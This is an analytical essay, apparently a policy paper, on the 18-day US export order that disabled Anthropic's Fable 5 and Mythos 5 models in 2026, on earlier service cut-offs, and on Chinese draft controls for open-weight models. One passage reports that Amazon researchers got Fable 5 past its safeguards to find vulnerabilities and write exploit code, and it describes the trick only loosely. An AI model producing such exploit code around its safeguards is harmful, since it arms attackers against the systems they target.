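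### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems against attack.

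At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. In the passage that Bloomberg (2026) published, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered such people inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

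Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality when someone sent a request, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Serving only American companies would not have solved the problem, because many of them employ foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that all its other models would keep working. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

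Two weeks later, Lutnick loosened the order for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, dated 26 June, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list contained more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), and Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

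Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. They had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but at first only on Anthropic's own platforms, so customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more narrowly, to the approved American organisations, and said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad. By then no licence was required. A foreign bank that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software therefore still seems to have needed the US government's agreement, with no published rule it could read or challenge.

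### What the government feared

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The alarm began with Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

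The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) mentions reports that the government gave the company ninety minutes to act.

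Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the order did little to keep this particular ability from Chinese or Russian intelligence, because the US government could not switch off a Chinese model.

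They do not show whether the same trick could have unlocked something worse, which may have been the officials' real concern. But Christakis cites reporting by *The New York Times* that some of those officials later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting the company.

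Some observers suspected that a grudge lay behind the June order, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to blacklist the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Nobody outside the government can say how much the feud mattered. If it did, foreign customers lost their model partly because of a quarrel between their supplier and its government, which they could not have ended by making a concession. Hirschman, and Keohane and Nye, mostly wrote about governments that put pressure on the country they cut off, whereas here the users were bystanders.

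### An untested legal power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company as soon as the company receives it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends these unpublished letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

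*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that risk reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries. The firm thinks officials had some factual basis for fearing that exports might reach such services, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

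A bigger difficulty is whether renting out a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein observes that the weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, but customers of a closed model never receive them. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of software on a server is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

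Legion LegalTech, an American software company with developers in Canada, sued the US government, claiming a "contractual right" to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. It did not sue Anthropic. In the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion accepted that Anthropic had only obeyed a command under threat of penalties. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

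Legion's case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the US government may do this. That uncertainty does little to protect foreign customers. A supplier that receives such a letter faces criminal penalties immediately but would wait months for a court decision, so it will probably switch the model off before challenging the letter.

Christakis found no law that would have let the government withdraw the models from Americans as quickly. The president can use emergency economic powers only when a threat comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct what companies produce. The American government can therefore stop foreigners' access more easily than Americans', even when it would prefer to stop everyone's.

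### What customers lost

Customers had no notice. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not offer refunds in its announcement of Fable 5's return. Subscribers could use the model for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to pay for it with usage credits.

The loss depended mostly on whether a customer's work needed Fable 5 specifically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 was worth 100 a month to a customer and Opus 4.8 was worth 90. Over the 19 days without Fable 5, the customer would lose about 6 if it switched at once, but about 63 if its product worked only with Fable 5. Few customers can have depended on Fable 5 that much, because it had been on sale for little more than three days. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* reported that Legion told the court every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations, but Legion must have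 managed without Fable 5 before it went on sale.

Users of Mythos 5 probably lost more, because they were defending computer networks and, according to Anthropic, no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon found over 99% of the time, and admitted that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. A programmer in Lyon who had used Fable 5 for debugging on 11 June might have found it less helpful on 2 July and had no way to get the earlier version back, whereas someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using the same version.

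Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models that matter for national security, computing power for testing and research, and quick reports of serious misuse. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". These promises may make another sudden order less likely, because officials will have raised their objections before a release. The promises also give Washington more say over what foreign customers can buy.

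### How allies reacted

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials saw the dangers of advanced AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reported that he urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if access was repeatedly turned on and off. He also promised more money for French AI.

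*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected blunter responses from across Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country which depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, though the pilots could have lasted three days at most.

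European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that governments might need to act against dangerous models but objected to treating Europe like everyone else. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the timing was awkward because Brussels was about to join an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known of their dependence but "never really felt" it.

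The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Macron also talked to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about ways around the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Trusted-partner status would make a sudden cut-off less likely. But the US government would presumably decide who qualified, so a partner that relied on this status would have a new reason not to annoy it.

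*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, recommends that France and Europe develop their own frontier models and that every organisation keep an up-to-date assessment of the risk. The council also warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off. This is true of a service that an American company operates, but less clearly true of a closed model installed on a ministry's own disconnected machines.

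The council treats the order as a deliberate move against non-American users. Christakis, who teaches law at Grenoble, disagrees. Americans lost the models at the same time as Europeans and, if the reports are accurate, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone and used export law only because it was the quickest tool.

Christakis has the better explanation for 12 June, but it fits what followed less well. The organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June were American, while allied organisations with the same kind of networks to defend were still waiting. The government's motive matters for predicting the next order. A government alarmed about one model will probably relent once the developer fixes it, but one that wants something from Europe would keep the model off until Europe agreed. The events of June 2026 are mainly evidence of how the first kind of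 government behaves.

### Earlier cut-offs

**Nayara Energy, 2025.** Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other online services without warning. Nayara complained that no Indian or American law required this and that it could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It moved its email to an Indian company, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service after about eight days, before the court ruled. Neither company is based in the European Union, so a user may have to consider sanctions from governments other than its own and its supplier's.

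In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services after a process in which it had stayed in touch with the court. Who closed the account is still disputed. The French council adds that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is also under US sanctions, can no longer use American digital services. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

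**Adobe in Venezuela, 2019.** President Trump signed an order against the Venezuelan government in August 2019. On 7 October Adobe, which makes Photoshop, told all its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts because of the order, and gave them three weeks, until 28 October, to download their files. It first refused refunds, saying the order forbade them, but later agreed to give them. On 28 October Adobe announced that it had obtained an American licence to continue its service. The French council describes this as a suspension, but most customers probably never lost the service.

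**OpenAI in China, 2024.** OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but many developers there used them through intermediaries. In late June 2024, it warned them that it would begin blocking their requests on 9 July. Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, immediately offered free usage and help with switching. OpenAI did not reverse its decision, but business customers could still use its models through Microsoft's cloud.

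**Chinese-owned companies, 2025.** In September 2025, Anthropic extended its China ban to Chinese-owned companies outside China and announced no transition period. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If the loss were $200 million, it would be about 4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was then about $5 billion. The customers could use other models, though many programmers preferred Claude.

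### The Pentagon meets a supplier's limits

A supplier can also refuse a particular use while continuing the service, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. In that case, however, both parties are American, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, ended the relationship.

According to Amodei's (2026) *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the Pentagon was using Claude widely by February 2026 for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that attack targets without a human decision. Amodei estimated that the company already supported 98 or 99% of potential uses, PPC Land reports.

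On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, according to WFMD. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government also forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

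Anthropic sued, and judges have disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had punished the company for its opinions and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She struck down one of two designations and blocked the wider bans. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case.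 The case was still open in November, according to Krumins (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A European defence ministry could make Hegseth's argument about any closed American model, but it would have less power to act on it because it could not blacklist the supplier from the American market. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could train away many of the refusals, and the developer would have no daily control over how it used the model, though some licences forbid military use. The ministry would also lose an outside check. Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI is not yet reliable enough for them, and removing the supplier's ability to object does not make a model more reliable.

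Although the Pentagon had a willing replacement the same day, Trump gave it six months to switch, which suggests that an orderly switch takes time. An army that lost its model as suddenly as Fable 5's customers did would have gone 19 days without it, when it might have planned on 180 days to switch carefully.

### Do cut-offs last?

| Case | Notice | Duration | Remedy | Substitute at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
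| Fable 5, 2026 | None | 19 days, longer on other companies' clouds | Apology, no announced refund | Yes, slightly weaker models |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | None | About 14 days for approved American organisations, longer for others | None announced | Only weaker models |
| Nayara and Microsoft, 2025 | None | About 8 days | Lawsuit, then full service | For email, but not for data Microsoft held |
| Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | Unclear | No known return | None known | Yes, a Swiss provider |
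| Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | 3 weeks | Licence arrived on the last day | Refunds offered, then service continued | Partly |
| OpenAI in China, 2024 | About 2 weeks | No return | None | Yes, Chinese models and Microsoft's cloud |
| Anthropic and Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | None announced | No end announced | None | Yes, other developers' models |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | 6 months, set by the buyer's side | Still in court | Mixed rulings | Yes, OpenAI within hours |

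Some of this evidence supports renting. Fable 5 and Nayara's email came back within three weeks, and Adobe's customers probably never lost their accounts. No supplier in the table dropped a customer simply because another would pay more.

In the cases where service came back, though, the supplier wanted to keep the customer, and the supplier's government either eventually agreed or had never asked for the cut-off. Service stayed off where the US government regarded the user as an adversary or the supplier wanted the user gone. A French ministry's situation is much closer to Nayara's than to a Chinese software company's. But the court's prosecutor was a British lawyer working in the Netherlands, so being a citizen of one American ally and living in another doesn't guarantee access.

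Foreign income gives suppliers a good reason to resist a cutoff. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily in the first days after the order, and the company had hundreds of millions of users to win back. This income restrains the government less, because the government receives only the tax on it. It doesn't always restrain suppliers either, since Anthropic gave up its Chinese-owned customers.

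Contracts seem to help most when a supplier cuts off service out of its own caution. Microsoft restored Nayara's service two days after the lawsuit became public, which suggests that Nayara's claim to have paid for its licences had some effect, although Microsoft may also have concluded that European sanctions did not apply. Legion's supplier was under an order from its own government, so even with a contract, Legion had nobody useful to sue except that government.

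Restoring access within weeks reassures only users who can wait that long. A supplier state trying to pressure an army in a crisis would not need to cut off the model for 19 days.

### What 18 days can show

The June order showed that the American government can make an American developer withdraw a rented model from the whole world in one evening, and neither an alliance nor a contract delayed it. The theory of weaponized interdependence predicts this for rented models, though it describes a government that picks its targets, and Lutnick's order affected everyone.

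The order is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen. Paid access to advanced chatbots has existed for about four years, with one known order of this kind. If such orders arrived at random at a steady rate, the 95% range for that rate would run from less than one a century to more than one a year. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because governments worry more about models as the models get better at hacking.

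The harm is just as hard to extrapolate. Fable 5 was three days old, and the same company still offered a model that was nearly as good. An order covering all of a supplier's models, after customers had built on them for two years, would probably do more harm. So would an order covering every American developer, which would leave renters with Chinese models or much weaker ones.

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, another American developer limited access to its new models. According to Mayer Brown, it released them, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer, which Axios's account indicates was OpenAI, called this a short-term step. Foreign customers outside the group had to wait for the next version, but they lost no service and had no broken contract to complain about, because they had never had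 these models.

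## Government rules and company decisions on future releases

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a developer can keep its next model closed, and its government can forbid it from releasing the weights. A third country's government can slow the developer down by denying it computing power, and can make existing copies legally risky to use. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, most users' access to the next version depends primarily on the Chinese government.

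### What Beijing discussed in July

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry, its state planning agency and other authorities had been meeting AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), for about a month. The officials wanted to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open-weight. *China May Be Putting an Export Gate on Its Most Powerful AI* (2026) stresses that this was not yet policy and might apply only to future models. The officials also considered making leaks of model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The options for publication went as far as a ban, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

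Ten days later Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who thought the speech settled the matter. The second of Xi's four points called for security and control, and the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

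Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before the speech and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Webster argues that the Chinese government can certainly stop such a release, so officials must have judged the risk acceptable. That inference is reasonable but slightly hasty, because the ministries had started their talks only in June and may not have had a rule ready.

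Webster thinks dissidents' use of powerful models is unlikely to change officials' minds, because the state already monitors who goes online, the models have political censorship built in, and running the best ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger, because a model that anyone can download can be used to find weaknesses in Chinese networks as well as foreign ones.

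### The draft of 16 October

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export ("prohibited") or may export only with a licence ("restricted"). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 of the 40 as prohibited and 26 as restricted.

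The AI prohibitions are fairly narrow. They include tools that write malicious code, the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The restrictions matter more to ordinary foreign users. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for a Chinese magazine, lists three tests for a large model's core technology, any one of which is enough:

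- training used at least 10^26 calculations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, meets the size test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is too small for that test but meets the ranking test because it is in the top ten. The ranking test will always cover the current top ten, and the other two will cover more models each year as models grow. A foreign user that wants the best available model will usually want one that the restrictions cover.

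What the restrictions mean for that user depends on how it gets the model.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft export controls exclude **online access** through programming interfaces, websites, apps and software sold as a service. A foreign company could therefore keep paying for online access to a restricted Chinese model. According to 荣, small models that run on a user's own device are also exempt.

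The restrictions mainly target deployment abroad. A Chinese company would need a licence to install an unpublished restricted model on machines in another country. It would also need one to sell the technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign buyer take control of the company that owns it.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, including anything that developers have released as open source or described in academic papers. This exempts the published versions of Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as 荣 explains, but not Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. A ministry that already holds Kimi K3 would lose nothing. The exemption also makes it harder for Moonshot to argue that the words "applicable laws" in its licence forbid foreign use.

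How the rules apply to **new open-source releases** is less clear. The exemption covers only technology already in the public domain, which excludes unpublished models. The commerce ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would be pointless if publishing needed no licence. A developer would therefore probably need permission to publish each new leading model. Beijing could refuse only before release, because the exemption would protect everyone who had the weights once they were public.

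It matters how simple the simplified procedure turns out to be. Under China's ordinary rules for restricted technology, officials have 30 working days to review an application and another 15 to issue the licence after the exporter signs a contract with the foreign buyer. That comes to about nine weeks, plus the time to negotiate the contract. An open release has no buyer and no contract, so the ordinary procedure would hardly work for it.

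### Registration and the releases since October

Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register certain transfers abroad, even though the ministries are still working on the final rules. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said that the requirement applied even to exports already under way, and that export control does not usually mean an export ban.

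On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), the registration covered both releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. This supports the view that Beijing treats publishing a model as an export. It also suggests that registration takes less than a week when officials have no objection. But a government that wanted to reassure foreign customers would publicise cases like these, so they are poor evidence of how officials handle applications they dislike.

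Other developers kept publishing too. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In early November, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size limit. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final list, so developers still had to register but did not yet need the proposed licences.

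### Free to rent, licensed to own

Under China's draft, a foreign user could rent a Chinese model without any decision from Beijing, but would have to wait for Beijing to let the developer publish new weights. For future versions, this reverses the usual advice from people who worry about dependence, which is to hold a copy rather than rent. The American order of June 2026 did the opposite, stopping access to two hosted models but leaving published weights unrestricted.

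| What a foreign user wants | China's draft | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To rent a closed model online | No licence | Normally no licence, but the June order required one for two models |
| To keep using published weights | No licence | No export licence |
| To download a new leading open-weight model | Developer probably needs a simplified licence | Developer needs no export licence |
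| To install an unpublished model on its own machines | Licence if restricted, forbidden if prohibited | No standing rule since May 2025, but officials can demand a licence by letter |

The draft offers renters only limited reassurance, because Beijing could add online access to the catalogue later. Even without that change, Chinese authorities could read or block any request sent to a Chinese company's servers. If the draft pushes foreigners to rent models instead of downloading them, it will increase Beijing's power over those users, whatever its purpose. The purpose may be partly commercial, since renting out models brings in money. Renting also fits the ministry's stated aim of preventing misuse, because a company can monitor the customers of a model it hosts.

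The draft also gives Beijing a way to single out one country, which is almost impossible with an open release. Suppose two governments each pay Alibaba to install a closed model on their own machines. Each installation has a named customer, so officials could approve one and refuse the other. They used the catalogue in a similar way in August 2020. While ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, and the sale then needed Beijing's approval.

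Developers can't easily escape Chinese regulation by moving abroad. The start-up Manus built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. 荣 regards the case as an important reason for the October draft.

### Washington and published weights

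American export rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models above a threshold of 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in China's draft. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. A company that needed a licence to send a model to a foreign customer could therefore publish the weights worldwide without one. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to AI Central.

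The exclusion reflects a practical limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The US Constitution may also limit what Washington could do before publication, while Beijing faces no comparable obstacle in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, some American judges treated source code as speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas. That argument would be weaker for model weights because people don't read them that way.

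In July 2026, reports spread that some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the officials presented the restrictions as retaliation for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They believed Chinese developers had distilled American closed models without permission.

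Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, whose successors now run most of the internet and serve the American military. Some think tanks agreed. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that policies that impede American open-weight developers are the greatest single threat to the country's lead.

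Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Anthropic denied ever advocating one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", which leaves room for rules on dangerous models. Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban a terrible idea, but objects that the industry campaign went too far if it aimed to exempt open models from safety requirements that closed models would face.

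Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, made a more basic criticism, calling open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If rivals can offer a copy for little more than the cost of running it, the company that paid for the training may never earn its money back. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues in reply that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and proprietary models. Even if Ball's argument does not justify a ban, it is worrying for a country that relies on free releases, because someone has to pay for those releases too.

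Washington had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no new Entity List entries for their developers. In Congress, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have prohibited importing Chinese AI technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have kept Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

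The administration then did much of what the second bill proposed. It ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry condemned the order on 20 October, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reported that on 19 October the State Department had sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets. None of the five makes a leading open-weight model. But if officials decided that distillation was also theft of trade secrets, they might use the same sanctions against companies that make such models.

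### How a holder could lose the right to use its copy

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. A government would have no hope of finding every copy, but it could make most large organisations stop using the models, because they obey the law, have auditors and buy from companies that also obey the law. An American ban could affect a European ministry's use of its copy of Kimi K3 in several ways.

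Government rules could disrupt the ministry's use of K3 most quickly through its American suppliers. If the US government imposed full financial sanctions on Moonshot, Americans could no longer do business with it. Lawyers might argue about whether running a free copy of the model counts as doing business, but a large American cloud company would have to end the agreement under which it sells access to K3. American contractors who maintain the ministry's own copy might also stop, to be safe. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would have less effect, because that list restricts only what others supply to Moonshot.

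The US government could also claim that its law covers the model itself. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules, reasoning that Huawei had probably made them with controlled American technology. Officials might make a similar argument about a model if they believed its developer had trained it on smuggled American chips. The argument would be strained, and a foreign ministry might ignore it, but a bank with a branch in New York probably would not.

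The ministry's own government could also give in to pressure, as Britain did over Huawei's 5G equipment. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, against American wishes. That May the United States restricted Huawei's chip supply, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future equipment. In July the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had installed, even though they owned it and it still worked. The government put the cost of this and earlier restrictions at up to £2 billion.

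An army would probably give up the model under pressure sooner than a ministry of culture would, because its allies can refuse to share intelligence with a system they distrust. Companies that sell to the American government would also be affected if Washington extended its October order from agencies to their contractors. In all these cases, the user still has a working copy, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing has to do anything. Owning a copy protects the user from the supplier state but not from a third state it depends on for other things.

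### Why companies give models away

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2024 that his company could release its Llama models because its business was not selling access to AI, and that it did not want to depend on a rival's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. By 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to offer its next large model only as a service, according to a commission's paper quoted by longform.social. Meta still gives some models away. Hedlin links to one of them, Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device.

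Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. It later released an open version of its top model, Qwen3.8-Max. Other American companies have become more open since Meta pulled back from open releases. OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in August 2025, and Nvidia followed with Nemotron 3 in March 2026.

Companies release open models for different reasons, some of which will probably last longer than others. Nvidia's is the most durable, because it sells chips and every free model needs chips to run. Alibaba hopes that people who use Qwen will also buy its cloud services. Young companies such as Moonshot want attention from investors and potential staff. According to Webster, they also lack the chips to serve many customers while training the next model, so they lose less by letting others run their models.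 A company that became famous or got more chips would have less reason to publish. Moonshot has begun to charge large hosts for Kimi K3, which may keep publication worthwhile for longer.

The Jamestown Foundation describes the Chinese state's support for open weights as a hedge against American chip bans and a way to widen the market for Chinese AI chips. An article in Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies once used to enter telecoms markets in poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison works for a country that gets its models, chips and data centres together from China, but it is much weaker for a ministry that runs Kimi on American chips and can replace it with another model after some testing.

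### Will the releases continue?

The clearest warning that Chinese open-weight releases might not continue comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which Vivek Chilukuri wrote for CNAS in October, describes the draft controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, with implications for foreign governments and companies. CNAS's July article argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, each open release spreads capabilities that Beijing cannot take back, so openness becomes harder to reconcile with security. If that is right, the releases since October are weak evidence that future models will be released too, because officials will become stricter as the models become more dangerous.

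Catherine Thorbecke reads the same draft more calmly in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), arguing that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the flow of open models but is not doing so now. Even signaling this ability gives Beijing some influence, of the unspoken kind that Baldwin described.

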